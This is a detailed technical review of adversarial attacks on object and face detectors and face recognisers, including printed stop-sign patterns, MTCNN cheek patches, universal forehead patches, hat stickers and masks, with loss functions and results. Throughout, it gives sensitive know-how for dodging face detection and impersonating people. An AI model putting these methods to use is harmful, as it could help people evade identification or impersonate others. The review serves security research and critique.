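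Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argue in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that detectors cannot place their boxes exactly, because a search fine enough to do so would also produce more false detections. The classification stage therefore sees the same object at varying positions and sizes within the box. For example, if a face is 100 pixels wide, one box might fit it exactly while another is 125 pixels wide. Faster R-CNN converts the contents of both boxes to a grid of the same size, so any pattern on the face comes out a fifth smaller in the second. The scale also changes when the person walks towards the camera. A pattern that works at only one scale will probably fail in some of these boxes, and the detector needs to recognise the face in only one box to detect it.

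### Two papers that doubted physical attacks

The Illinois group spent most of 2017 arguing that physical attacks on detectors did not work. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) used three standard methods to alter 100 photographs of stop signs. In the image files, the attacks lowered YOLO's detection rate from 30% to between 0 and 8%. The initial rate was low because many of the signs were far away. The group then cropped the signs, computed new patterns for them, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At a metre and a half, it found 28% and 27%.

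The group also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windshield. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs, and the group argued that a car could still stop by taking a majority vote over successive frames.

These attacks were weak by later standards. The group computed each pattern from a single photograph, without averaging over distances or angles. Their loss function also pushed down all of YOLO's outputs at once, including the box coordinates, and they acknowledged that much of this effort was wasted.

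By October another group had made posters and stickers that led a traffic-sign classifier to misread real stop signs. Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's pictures and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. The classifier had been given 32-by-32-pixel images cropped to the sign, and the Illinois group argued that this close cropping removed most of the variation in size and viewing angle that a detector has to handle. They gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need a significance test. They did not rule out patterns that could fool a detector, but said there was "no evidence that such patterns exist". Two months later, three of the four authors presented evidence that they do.

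### One pattern for many frames

The December method starts from a shared texture $\mathcal T$, a flat picture of the object's surface. For each training frame $\mathcal I_i$, a map $\mathcal M_i$ records where each point of the texture appears in that frame and how brightly. For stop signs, the team marked the eight corners by hand in every frame, which is enough to fix the map. They then looked for the texture that minimises

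$$\Phi(\mathcal T)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{b\in\mathcal B(\mathcal I(\mathcal M_i,\mathcal T))}\phi(b)$$

Here $\mathcal I(\mathcal M_i,\mathcal T)$ is frame $i$ with the texture drawn onto the object, $\mathcal B$ is the set of boxes the detector labels as that object, and $\phi(b)$ is the score of box $b$. As an invented example, suppose one frame has boxes scoring 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and a second frame has a top score of 0.55. The loss is the mean of the top scores, 0.95 and 0.55, which is 0.75. Lowering the 0.40 score would change nothing, because the detector would still report the object from the highest-scoring box.

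The program computes the gradient for each frame, then uses the inverse of $\mathcal M_i$ to carry these gradients back to the texture, where it averages them. A spot on the texture therefore changes in the direction that helps most across all the frames. The update uses only the sign of the averaged gradient:

$$\mathcal T\leftarrow\mathcal T-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathcal T}\Phi\big)$$

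(The paper has a plus sign, but lowering the score requires a step against the gradient.) The step $\epsilon$ is the smallest change an image file can store, one brightness level out of 256, so a pixel needs at least 100 steps to change by 100 levels. The computation usually took hundreds or thousands of steps.

When the team took larger steps that scaled with the size of the gradient, the search stalled. They suggested two reasons. First, mapping gradients between the frames and the texture requires resizing them, which loses information. Second, the detector's response changes direction abruptly between small regions of image space, so a gradient is reliable only near the point where it was computed.

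The search stopped when the pattern fooled the detector in more than 90% of a separate set of validation frames, or after a fixed number of steps. In some runs the team added a penalty for distance from the original appearance, $\lambda\|\mathcal T-\mathcal T^{(0)}\|^2$. This penalty considerably changed how the patterns looked but did not make them small.

This method takes its viewing conditions from recorded video, whereas Athalye and colleagues simulated theirs. Its objective has no term for printing errors, unlike the one the Carnegie Mellon group had used a year earlier.

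### A shared surface for a face

A stop sign is flat, so its corners determine where every other point lies, but a face is curved and changes expression. To locate the same points on a face in different images, Lu and colleagues used a 3D morphable model, a template face that a short list of numbers reshapes. Developers build such a model by fitting the same mesh of small triangles to 3D scans of many people, so that a given corner of the mesh always marks the same place, such as the tip of the nose. The differences between scans then show how the points move together from one person to another, or when someone smiles.

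The Illinois team built their model from FaceWarehouse, a database of three-dimensional facial expressions. Given identity parameters $w_i$ and expression parameters $w_e$, it produces a mesh $F(w_i,w_e)$. To fit the mesh to a frame, software first locates landmarks $l_k$ in the picture. The program then looks for the parameters and head pose that bring the matching points of the mesh closest to those landmarks:

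$$\min_{w_i,\,w_e,\,\text{pose}}\ \sum_k\big\|\Pi\big(F_k(w_i,w_e)\big)-l_k\big\|$$

where $F_k$ is the mesh point for landmark $k$, and $\Pi$ projects it into the picture for the given pose.

After the fit, each pixel of the face lies inside one triangle of the mesh. Three weights that add up to one, called barycentric coordinates, describe its position relative to the triangle's corners. If a point on the cheek has the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same triangle and weights locate that point in every frame where it is visible, even after the head has turned. The program can therefore combine the gradients from all the frames on one mesh and project the result back into each frame, which keeps the pattern attached to the skin as the view changes.

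### One hundred frames of one person

For the face data, the team filmed five videos of one still face from different distances and angles and took 20 frames from each. They used three videos to compute the pattern, one for validation and one for the test. Other researchers had developed the Faster R-CNN face detector.

On a single image, a faint change to the whole picture was enough to hide the face, and a slightly stronger one worked when the team altered only the face itself. One pattern for all the views was much harder to find. Adding up the paper's results for near and far views and for frontal and side views gives these totals:

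| Size of the alteration | Training frames in which the detector found the face | Validation frames | Test frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Medium | 7 of 60 | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Large | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The small alteration hid the face in every frame used to compute it but failed in most others, apparently because it had adapted to details specific to the training frames. Only the large alteration generalized to new frames, and Lu and colleagues describe it as the smallest they found that did. They do not quantify small, medium and large.

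The 1 in 20 result is weak evidence about other people, because all 100 frames show the same person. The 20 test frames also come from a single video, so they are much less informative than 20 independent photographs. The paper does not report how many of the unaltered test frames had a detected face, although the detector found the face in all the printed examples.

The team also changed the detector before attacking it. They thought it reported faces too readily, so they raised its confidence threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. A face that scored 0.7 after the attack would count as hidden, although the detector would have reported it at the original setting. They also raised the threshold for non-maximum suppression from 0.15 to 0.3, which normally lets more overlapping boxes through and would not by itself hide a face. Without results at the original settings, it is impossible to tell how many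 of the 19 missed faces the unmodified detector would have found.

The researchers recognised that a pattern over the whole face would be hard to wear, so they tried to confine it to one part, with a forehead sticker in mind. These attacks failed completely on faces, even with a very large number of steps and extremely strong colours. Later researchers did fool a different face detector with small patches, beginning with *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (2019).

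None of the three Illinois papers of 2017 includes a printed face pattern. In the December paper, the researchers based their expectation about faces on the stop signs, which gave mixed results when printed.

### What happened to the printed stop signs

For the signs, the team filmed 22 videos while approaching real stop signs and took five frames from each. They computed three patterns, printed them, stuck each to a real sign and drove past. They used an ordinary sign nearby as a comparison. The table shows how often Faster R-CNN detected a stop sign.

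| Pattern | Drawn into video frames | Printed and filmed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Second | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Third, much more extreme | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked in image files, but only the third clearly reduced detection when printed. The ordinary sign was 20 inches across and the patterned signs were 30, so the comparison probably understates the patterns' effect.

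The third sign's success also depended on its background. In front of trees, the detector found it in 13 of 77 frames and the ordinary sign in 71 of 77. Against the sky, the counts were 65 of 132 and 80 of 128, a much smaller difference. The authors conceded that poor contrast with the trees may have helped to hide the sign. Chen and colleagues objected more strongly that the alteration was very large and that even a person would find the sign hard to see.

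The team tried two simple defences on the stop signs, both of which remove fine detail from the image before detection. One halved the resolution and then restored the original size, and the other smoothed the picture by reducing its total variation. Both restored detection in all ten images that the team had attacked individually, but neither helped much against patterns computed for many views. For example, the detector found the third printed sign in 78 of 209 frames without a defence, 72 with the first and 85 with the second. The team suggested, but did not test, that faint alterations work by accumulating many tiny numerical effects, which any processing disturbs, whereas large ones act as visible shapes that the detector recognises as something else.

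### Whether predicting boxes protects a detector

Lu and colleagues concluded that the box prediction step acts as a natural defence, because every pattern that worked across views required large changes. The geometric argument makes this plausible, but their experiment does not isolate the step. Their attacks on single images needed only tiny changes, even though the detector predicted boxes in those tests too. Large changes became necessary when one pattern had to work from many viewpoints. Fooling a classifier from many viewpoints could also be difficult, and the team noted visible artefacts on an image that others had designed to fool a classifier at several scales and orientations. To separate the effect of box prediction from that of changing viewpoints, they would have had to run the same computation against a classifier with the same videos.

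*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) supports part of the argument. The group, whose signs had not fooled the detectors in October, found that its first patterns failed as soon as the sign moved to another place in the picture. It overcame this by placing and rotating the sign at random while computing the pattern. Two printed bars on a real stop sign then hid it from a newer version of YOLO in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The group gives no detection rates for an unaltered sign under the same conditions, so the detector may have missed some of those frames even without the bars.

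Chen and colleagues did include that control. They averaged over positions, sizes and rotations, and altered only the red area of the sign so that people could still read the white letters. They then drove towards an altered sign and a real one side by side. Over three videos, one for each pattern, Faster R-CNN labelled the altered sign as a stop sign in one of 1,217 frames and found the real sign in all of them. But the altered signs did poorly against other detectors. With the pattern that had no target label, six of the seven other detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 test photographs.

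Box prediction makes an attack harder to compute, but it did not stop an attacker who had the detector's weights and included position and scale in the computation. In July 2017 the Illinois group thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) calls them a huge risk. It describes the alterations as imperceptible, although the printed signs that fooled detectors were plainly visible.

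### The claim to be first

Lu and colleagues wrote in December 2017 that nobody had demonstrated a successful attack on a detector, and they called their adversarial examples the first to fool one. This is wrong for detectors in general, because Sharif and colleagues had already hidden faces from the Viola-Jones detector in 2016. The December paper cites that study only in a list of references on how hard it is to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016) had also examined the security of face detection, on the grounds that detection is simpler to study than recognition and that recognition normally depends on it.

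The claim fails for neural-network detectors too. In March 2017, Xie and colleagues published an attack on Faster R-CNN, the same type of detector, which the December paper does not cite. They gave each candidate box $t_n$ a wrong label $l'_n$ in place of its correct label $l_n$, and minimised

$$L=\sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(x,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x,t_n)\big]$$

where $f_c(x,t_n)$ is the score of label $c$ for that box in image $x$. Minimising this lowers the correct scores and raises the wrong ones for all the boxes together. On 4,952 test images, the best of their four detectors fell from 72.07 to 3.36 in mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same alterations, accuracy stayed at 71.97, so the arrangement of the changes caused the errors and their strength alone did not. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on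 Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey from the following January, lists this work among attacks on object detection.

The Illinois group's results also contradict the claim. In July, Lu and colleagues had reported that their method could "generate adversarial images that fool detectors reliably", and the drop in YOLO's detection rate supported this.

A narrower claim about printed objects is easier to defend, because the attacks by Xie's group and the 2016 attack on Viola-Jones altered only image files. The main evidence for it is the third stop sign, and a competing result appeared within weeks. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), from the group behind the October signs, also dates from December and describes stickers that fooled YOLO and often Faster R-CNN. The group had not yet published its algorithm and, according to Chen and colleagues,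 had shown only an indoor video at short range.

The December experiment on faces differed from both earlier digital attacks. Sharif and colleagues had altered each photograph separately to evade a detector built from hand-designed features, and Xie and colleagues had attacked general object detectors. The Illinois team used a single pattern to hide a face from a neural network trained to find faces, and it worked across a range of distances and angles.

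## Patches that hide a face from a detector

The Illinois team could hide a face only by covering all of it. Makeup and a change of hairstyle had been enough against an older detector, Viola-Jones. Harvey's *CV Dazzle* describes a series of looks that he began in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. They were meant to hide a face from that detector while leaving it visible to people.

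### Makeup against the Viola-Jones detector

Each yes-or-no vote in Viola-Jones compares the brightness of neighbouring areas of the picture. Harvey used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies the best of many candidates, to produce the images that scored highest as faces. These images suggested that the most important features were the dark areas around the eyes, the bridge of the nose, the shadow beneath the nose and the symmetry of the face. His designs reverse or interrupt the usual contrasts, for example with hair across the bridge of the nose or pale makeup on an area that is normally dark. A design works if it makes the face fail any one of the detector's 20 to 25 stages.

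Harvey ran photographs of five looks through four versions of the face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. The detector missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. One version looks for faces in profile and might have missed a frontal portrait even without makeup, so the results from the other three are better evidence. Those three missed the face in all 15 tests, although Harvey gives no results for the same people without makeup. The photographs had the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and he warns that overhead light would change the shadows and therefore the outcome.

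These designs do not work against neural detectors, which have no fixed list of light and dark areas to disturb. A neural detector learns its features from labelled photographs, which already include painted and partly covered faces. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) trained the detector in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* on WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 pictures. Its 393,703 labelled faces vary in makeup, lighting, pose and how much of the face is hidden.

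According to Harvey, security systems probably stopped using Viola-Jones between 2013 and 2016. Since 2016 he has advised against using the first five CV Dazzle looks. He considers CV Dazzle a strategy that needs a new design for each algorithm. In 2020 he added two looks aimed at neural networks, but his table of results covers only the first five.

### Printed patches against a three-stage detector

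In 2019, Edgar Kaziakhmedov and four colleagues in Moscow used printed patches to attack MTCNN, a face detector that passes a picture through three neural networks in turn (*Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*).

1. P-Net slides a window of 12 by 12 pixels over the picture and estimates whether each position holds a face. The window has a fixed size, so the program also makes a series of smaller copies of the picture, each 0.709 times the size of the one before. A face of any size then roughly fills the window in one of the copies. The program then applies non-maximum suppression.
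2. R-Net examines the remaining boxes at 24 by 24 pixels and refines them.
3. O-Net makes the final decision and locates the facial landmarks.

With the usual settings, MTCNN counts a region as a face only if it scores at least 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 in its three networks. The team attacked only the face score of P-Net, the first network, because a region that fails there never reaches the other two. P-Net works on very coarse pictures. The program shrinks a face 120 pixels wide to a tenth of its size to fit P-Net's window, so a patch 40 pixels wide on the cheek becomes 4 pixels wide. The team expected this shrinking to make MTCNN resistant to small marks on a face. It also means that a patch has to rely on a few broad areas of light and dark.

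For a patch whose pixels $p_{j,k}$ run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the team minimised

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{3}L_{\text{clf},i}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(p)+\beta\sum_{j,k}(1-p_{j,k})$$

The first term measures P-Net's face scores at three picture sizes, chosen around the size that contributes most to detection. $\mathrm{TV}$ is total variation, the smoothness penalty that the Carnegie Mellon group had used for its frames. The optional last term penalises dark pixels. The team intended it for surgical masks, on which large black areas would look odd.

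The program computed each patch over a batch of pictures with different head positions and brightness, and varied the patch's size. To learn how a flat rectangle appears on a curved cheek, the researchers put a printed grid on the face and measured where its corners fell in the picture.

Kaziakhmedov and colleagues printed the patches in black and white and filmed them at close, middle and far distances in two arrangements, one with a patch on each cheek and one with patches on a surgical mask. They also varied the size ratio between successive copies of the picture, which changes the sizes at which P-Net sees the face, and averaged the results over 1,000 frames for each ratio. They report that MTCNN missed the face significantly more often with the patches, but they show the miss rates only in a chart, without exact numbers. The attack was white-box, and they note that it did not transfer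 well to people whose pictures they had not used to compute the patches.

The videos show that a pattern on part of a face can hide it from a neural detector, which the Illinois team had not managed. The Illinois result could still be correct, because the detectors and patch positions differ. P-Net is a shallow network that processes 144 pixels at a time, whereas Faster R-CNN passes hundreds of proposed boxes through a much deeper network. The Illinois team had a forehead sticker in mind, while the Moscow patches sat on the cheeks or the mask. A direct test would use patches of the same size and position against both detectors.

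An impersonator, by contrast, needs a pattern that leaves the face detectable. *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (2023) presents a method that adjusts the pattern until the altered face is detected and matches the target. To control detection by MTCNN, the method also needs access only to P-Net.

### A generator that alters the whole picture

Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, attacked Faster R-CNN, the type of detector that the Illinois team had used for faces. They worked only with image files and did not confine the changes to a patch. Instead, they trained a generator, a network that takes in a photograph and returns a faint alteration to add to it. For a photograph $x$ and its altered version $x'$, the generator learns to minimise

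$$\|x-x'\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(Z_i^{\text{face}}-Z_i^{\text{background}},\,0\big)$$

where $Z_i^{\text{face}}$ and $Z_i^{\text{background}}$ are the detector's raw scores for box $i$. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward detection.) The first term keeps the alteration small. In the sum, a box with a face score of 4.0 and a background score of 1.5 adds 2.5, while a box that already counts as background adds nothing. Training therefore concentrates on the boxes that the detector still classes as faces.

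The test used 600 portraits from 300-W, a standard dataset for locating facial landmarks. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector found 597 faces in the original pictures and 3 in the altered ones. At 0.5, it found 599 and 8, so a strict threshold does not explain this result, although it might explain some of the Illinois frames. The trained generator altered 1,000 pictures in 1.21 seconds, while a standard attack that optimises each picture separately took more than 6,300 seconds.

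This attack has no obvious physical version. The generator computes a new alteration for each photograph and can change any pixel, so nobody could print the pattern in advance and wear it. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 weakened the attack a little, raising the share of faces the detector found from 0.5% to 5%. At very low settings, the detector found most faces.

### Universal patches that turn into faces

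Yang and colleagues looked for a universal patch, meaning a single patch that would hide anyone's face. Their patch covers a quarter of the box around the face and sits at the top, over the forehead.

Their main detector covers the picture with a dense grid of predefined boxes in four sizes, called anchors, and scores each one as face or background. The overlap between two boxes $A$ and $B$ is their intersection over union:

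$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area of }A\cap B}{\text{area of }A\cup B}$$

During the detector's training, an anchor counts as a face if it overlaps a real face by more than 0.6 and as background if it overlaps by less than 0.4.

The simplest of their attacks, Patch-IoU, takes the $N$ anchors that overlap a real face by more than 0.6, with face scores $S_i$, and maximises

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log S_i$$

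which pushes those scores down. To measure the effect, the researchers used precision, the share of reported faces that are real, and recall, the share of real faces that the detector reports. On the easiest part of the WIDER FACE validation set, a patch that started as random noise lowered recall from 73.4% to 2.7%. It also lowered precision from 99.0% to 2.7%, because the patch had come to look like a face and the detector reported it as one. The same thing happened when the patch started as a picture of a parachute, a lemon or a bottle. It also happened with four types of detector and with patches of other sizes and positions.

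One reason is that the loss does not cover the patch itself. A box drawn tightly around the patch overlaps the box around the face by only 0.25, so the program does not lower that box's score. The patch can therefore become face-like without penalty, but this does not explain why a face-like patch helps to hide the real face. The detector's training rules may explain that, though Yang and colleagues do not test this. If the patch resembles a small face, the box around the real face looks four times too large for it, and the detector has learned to class such boxes as background.

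The paper's results for unoptimised patches fit this explanation. Pasting noise or a picture of an object onto the forehead lowered recall to between 52% and 55%, whereas pasting a photograph of another face lowered it to between 30% and 40%. The drop from a pasted face is large, although the paper states that there is no significant drop.

A false detection on the forehead defeats the purpose if the wearer wants to conceal that anyone is there. The team therefore designed three losses that choose boxes by their score:

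- Patch-Score lowers every box that scores above 0.5, wherever it lies. If the patch begins to pass for a face, its own box joins the set and the program lowers that score too.
- Patch-Score-Focal also multiplies each term by $S_i^2$, so that high-scoring boxes count for more. A box at 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and one at 0.6 has a weight of 0.36.
- Patch-Combination uses only boxes that score above 0.5 and overlap either the real face or the patch by more than 0.3. This excludes high-scoring boxes elsewhere in the background.

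The table gives the results for the easiest faces, with a detection threshold of 0.99.

| Patch on the face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 73.4% |
| Random noise, not optimised | 99.1% | 54.9% |
| Patch-IoU | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Patch-Score | 98.5% | 25.5% |
| Patch-Score-Focal | 98.4% | 23.1% |
| Patch-Combination | 98.2% | 20.6% |

The three score-based losses almost eliminate the false detections, but they hide fewer faces than Patch-IoU does. With Patch-Combination, the detector still finds 28% as many faces as it does without a patch. A patch of random noise of the same size lowers recall by 18.5 percentage points just by covering the forehead, which is about a third of the full effect. The threshold also favours the attacker, because a face that scores 0.98 counts as hidden. Even without a patch, the detector misses more than a quarter of the easiest faces and 77.5%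 of all faces in the validation set. A system with a lower threshold would probably find more of the patched faces.

The patches are much less effective when they are smaller. Shrinking the Patch-Combination patch to 90% of its original size raised the detector's recall from 20.6% to 35.4%, and shrinking it to 70% raised recall to 55.9%. Removing half of a Patch-IoU patch raised recall from 2.7% to between 31% and 47%, depending on which half was removed.

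Yang and colleagues also tested patches computed on other detectors against the main one. Patches computed on SSD and RetinaNet lowered its recall to 29.9% and 28.7%, barely lower than a pasted photograph of a face did. A patch computed on a version of Faster R-CNN lowered recall to 3.8%, but that version used the main detector as its first stage, so this result is weak evidence that patches transfer between different designs.

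This result also makes it likely that a patch on part of the face can defeat Faster R-CNN, contrary to what the Illinois experiments suggested. However, Yang and colleagues give no detection rates for Faster R-CNN itself. They pasted all their patches into image files and report no tests of printed patches.

### A pattern behind the person

In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) put an adversarial pattern in the background instead of on the face. Researchers call a pattern outside the object a remote patch. The group wanted to protect people's privacy, for example in online meetings and press conferences.

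Remote patches are difficult to use against face detectors for two reasons. First, a detector that has to find very small faces bases each decision on a small area around the face, so a patch elsewhere in the picture has little influence. Second, a face detector distinguishes only faces from background, so an attacker can't make it mistake a face for a similar class, as they could with a general object detector that has many classes.

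To get the pattern close to the face, the group tiled it across the whole background and placed the cut-out person on top. While computing the pattern, the program made each tile 5.58 times the area of the largest face so that the pattern would work for faces of different sizes. The loss is computed on boxes that overlap the real face by 0.3 to 0.6. The group intended to raise the scores of these misplaced boxes so that the detector would report them instead of the correct one, but minimising the formula in the paper would lower those scores.

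The experiments covered three detectors and two datasets. CASIA Gait B shows people walking indoors, and many of the faces are small. FaceForensics++ contains press-conference videos with mostly large faces. The table shows how many faces each detector still found when the pattern came from the same dataset as the test images.

| Detector | Walking indoors (3,000 faces) | Press conferences (3,315 faces) |
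|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 513 (17%) | 3,132 (94%) |
| S3FD | 1,967 (66%) | 3,227 (97%) |
| RetinaFace | 1,947 (65%) | 3,147 (95%) |

The pattern hid many of the small faces but very few of the large ones, the kind an online meeting would show. Some of the small faces counted as hidden may be ones that MTCNN and RetinaFace would have missed anyway. The researchers used S3FD to establish which faces were in the pictures, and they do not report how many of these the other two detectors found without the pattern.

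The group also did not test an ordinary tiled background. When they used a pattern computed on the other collection, the results barely changed; MTCNN, for example, found 512 small faces instead of 513. The group takes this as evidence that the pattern works across different kinds of pictures. It could also mean that the computed details matter little and any busy background makes small faces harder to find.

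All these tests used image files with one face each. A printed backdrop would add another problem, because its tiles would stay the same size as the speaker moved towards the camera.

For comparison, the group tested two older remote patches, each a single square placed at random. S3FD still found about 99% of the small faces with either patch, but one caused 38,235 false detections in 3,000 pictures, about 13 per picture, which could make it hard for software to pick out the real face.

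In 2015, Harvey designed HyperFace, a pattern that uses false faces as decoys against Viola-Jones. The detector finds many faces in the pattern, but Harvey says that it does not make the wearer invisible and that he has not tested it on any other algorithm. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* presented decoy images that no human would take for a face, and Viola-Jones still detected faces in them after they had been printed and photographed.

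## Patches on hats, skin and masks

People wearing the Carnegie Mellon frames only had to fool closed-set classifiers. From 2019, several groups printed larger patterns for hats, foreheads and face masks and tested them against ArcFace models, which compare embeddings. These patterns are meant to leave the face detectable but change how the recogniser identifies it, unlike the cheek and forehead patches used against detectors.

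### From class probabilities to a cosine

The Carnegie Mellon team had to retrain part of a network on their own photographs before they could test dodging. An embedding recogniser doesn't need retraining, because one reference photograph is enough to compute the cosine that the attacker lowers for dodging or raises for impersonation. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, rescale both cosine losses to between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to weigh against other terms such as total variation. For dodging, they add 1 to the cosine and halve the result, so a face that scores 0.70 against its owner's reference has a loss of 0.85, and one that scores 0 has a loss of 0.50.

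Neither loss contains the threshold, so researchers can report either the change in similarity or a success rate at one particular threshold.

### A sticker on a hat

In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) attacked a public ArcFace model by sticking a rectangular colour print to the front of a hat. They had the model's weights and computed a separate sticker for each wearer, designed only for dodging.

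A flat print changes shape on a hat because it curves around the head and tips backwards. The researchers modelled the curve as a parabola. With the origin at the sticker's centre, a point at horizontal distance $x$ moves to a new distance $x'$ and a depth $z'=a\,x'^2$, where $a$ sets how sharply the sticker bends. Paper doesn't stretch, so the distance along the curve has to equal the original distance:

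$$|x|=\frac{|x'|}{2}\sqrt{1+4a^2x'^2}+\frac{1}{4a}\ln\!\Big(2a|x'|+\sqrt{1+4a^2x'^2}\Big)$$

(The paper prints this with $x$ and $x'$ swapped, which would lengthen the sticker.) For example, if $a$ is 0.05 per centimetre, a point 8.8 cm from the centre of the flat sticker ends up 8 cm to the side and 3.2 cm further back.

The program then tilts the curved sticker to match the slope of the hat and draws it on a photograph of 600 by 600 pixels, before shrinking the picture to ArcFace's input size of 112 by 112. Drawing the sticker on the small picture would give its edges the wrong colours, because in a real system the resizing blends neighbouring pixels. The program varies the curvature, tilt and position slightly from one simulated picture to the next. The loss is the cosine similarity plus total variation with a small weight. Komkov and Petiushko left out the printability term after finding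 that it made no difference.

When the researchers let the program adjust the sticker's height, the sticker always moved down towards the eyes, so the wearers pulled their hats down as far as they would go. The patterns often resembled raised eyebrows. The researchers suggest this was because eyebrows are the most important feature of a face and the sticker was the only place to add them, but they didn't test this.

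Ten people aged 5 to 36 wore the stickers, each for one frontal photograph in even light. For all but the two youngest, similarity to the wearer's own reference was more than 0.5 lower with the sticker than in the same hat without it. The two youngest, aged 5 and 8, had lower scores to begin with. With the sticker, only one of the ten scores was above 0.2.

Komkov and Petiushko chose not to report a success rate. They note that thresholds for this model run from 0.328, if the operator tolerates false alarms in one search in ten, to 0.823, if the operator tolerates them in one in a thousand. Nine of the ten wearers would have gone unrecognised even at the lower threshold. The best match among 1,000 other people almost always scored higher than the wearer's own reference, so a system without a threshold would usually have returned a wrong name.

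The hat covers the same skin with or without the sticker, so hidden skin can't explain the drop. This is a better control than the Carnegie Mellon dodging tests had. The researchers also photographed each wearer with a plain white sticker, to fit the bending model, but they don't report the scores for those photos. Without those scores, or scores for a random pattern, it's unclear how much of the drop any bold print would have caused.

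Four of the ten then wore the same stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of light. Their similarity scores were higher than before, but still lower than without the stickers. Similarity stayed below 0.2 with the head bent forward, and rose as the head tipped back and the sticker turned out of view. The paper cautions that this sample is very small.

Zheng and colleagues took over the parabola for a sticker on the forehead and added what they thought AdvHat lacked. They trained a small network on a printed and photographed colour chart to predict how each colour would come out, and they included pictures of the wearer with different expressions. They also used curriculum learning, as Singh and colleagues did for brightness. Their program favours the easier conditions at first by giving each simulated condition $i$ the weight

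$$p_i=1-\frac{L_i}{\lambda}$$

where $L_i$ is the current loss under that condition and $\lambda$ grows during the computation. With $\lambda=0.5$, a condition with a loss of 0.2 has a weight of 0.6 and one with a loss of 0.4 has a weight of 0.2. When $\lambda$ reaches 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, so the hard conditions count almost as much as the easy ones.

They compare their 5,880 test images with 128 for AdvHat. The AdvHat figure is too high, since it matches the total number of photographs Komkov and Petiushko describe, including those they used to prepare the attack. Only 54 of these show someone wearing the adversarial sticker.

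### Patches on the forehead, nose and glasses

*On adversarial patches* (Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues, 2019) is by the same five Moscow researchers who hid faces from MTCNN. They used grey patches, because printing and photographing distort colours, and measured how the paper bends on the wearer's face instead of modelling the bend as a parabola. The wearer sticks on a printed chessboard, takes photographs with the head turned different ways, and marks the corners of the squares. The program fits a separate perspective transformation to each square, and together these approximate the bend. Glasses are nearly flat, so one transformation is enough for the whole frame.

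The first two authors acted as the attackers and tried to impersonate other people. In the paper, the signs of the dodging and impersonation losses are swapped. Before the attack, the photographs had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.70 with the wearer's own reference and below 0.30 with the target's. The table shows the average similarities when the attackers wore the printed patches.

| Patch | Size | Test photographs | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target |
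|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 16.5 × 6.4 cm overall | 5 | 0.305 | 0.363 |
| Forehead | 14 × 5 cm | 3 | 0.323 | 0.391 |

In both cases, the average similarity to the target was higher than to the wearer, which Pautov and colleagues count as success. It is doubtful that a real system would accept the impersonation. At AdvHat's lowest threshold, 0.328, the average scores would match both targets and neither wearer. At a threshold of 0.40, they would match nobody, so the attack would achieve dodging rather than impersonation. The averages also come from only eight photographs in total.

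The nose patch worked in image files only when it was at least 4.2 cm high, and printed versions failed in front of a camera even when enlarged. In general, the attack worked better with larger patches and with patches closer to the eyes, which agrees with the sticker's slide down the hat.

The 2019 AdvHat paper does not test glasses, although Zheng and colleagues credit it with verifying that eyeglass attacks fail against modern recognisers. Pautov and colleagues used large printed frames to roughly halve the wearer's similarity, so a pattern on glasses can affect ArcFace if the attacker computes it for an embedding model. They did not test the original Carnegie Mellon frames.

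Several small patches can replace one large patch. In *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) considered five places for stickers: the two brow ridges, the bridge of the nose and the two folds beside it. Their generator designs the pattern and outline of each sticker, and a 3D reconstruction of the face shows how the sticker will look on it. Using three stickers at a time, they report physical success rates about 50% higher than those of the Carnegie Mellon generator, for both dodging and impersonation. The systems they attacked used ArcFace and two other embedding networks but passed the embedding to a classifier, which still chose from a fixed list of names.

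### One mask for thirty people

Each of these patches was designed for one wearer. *Adversarial Mask* (2021), written during the COVID-19 pandemic by Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and Tel Aviv University, describes a single pattern intended to hide anyone who wore it, printed on a fabric face mask. The Carnegie Mellon group had also designed eyeglass frames to be shared by different wearers, but nobody had worn them.

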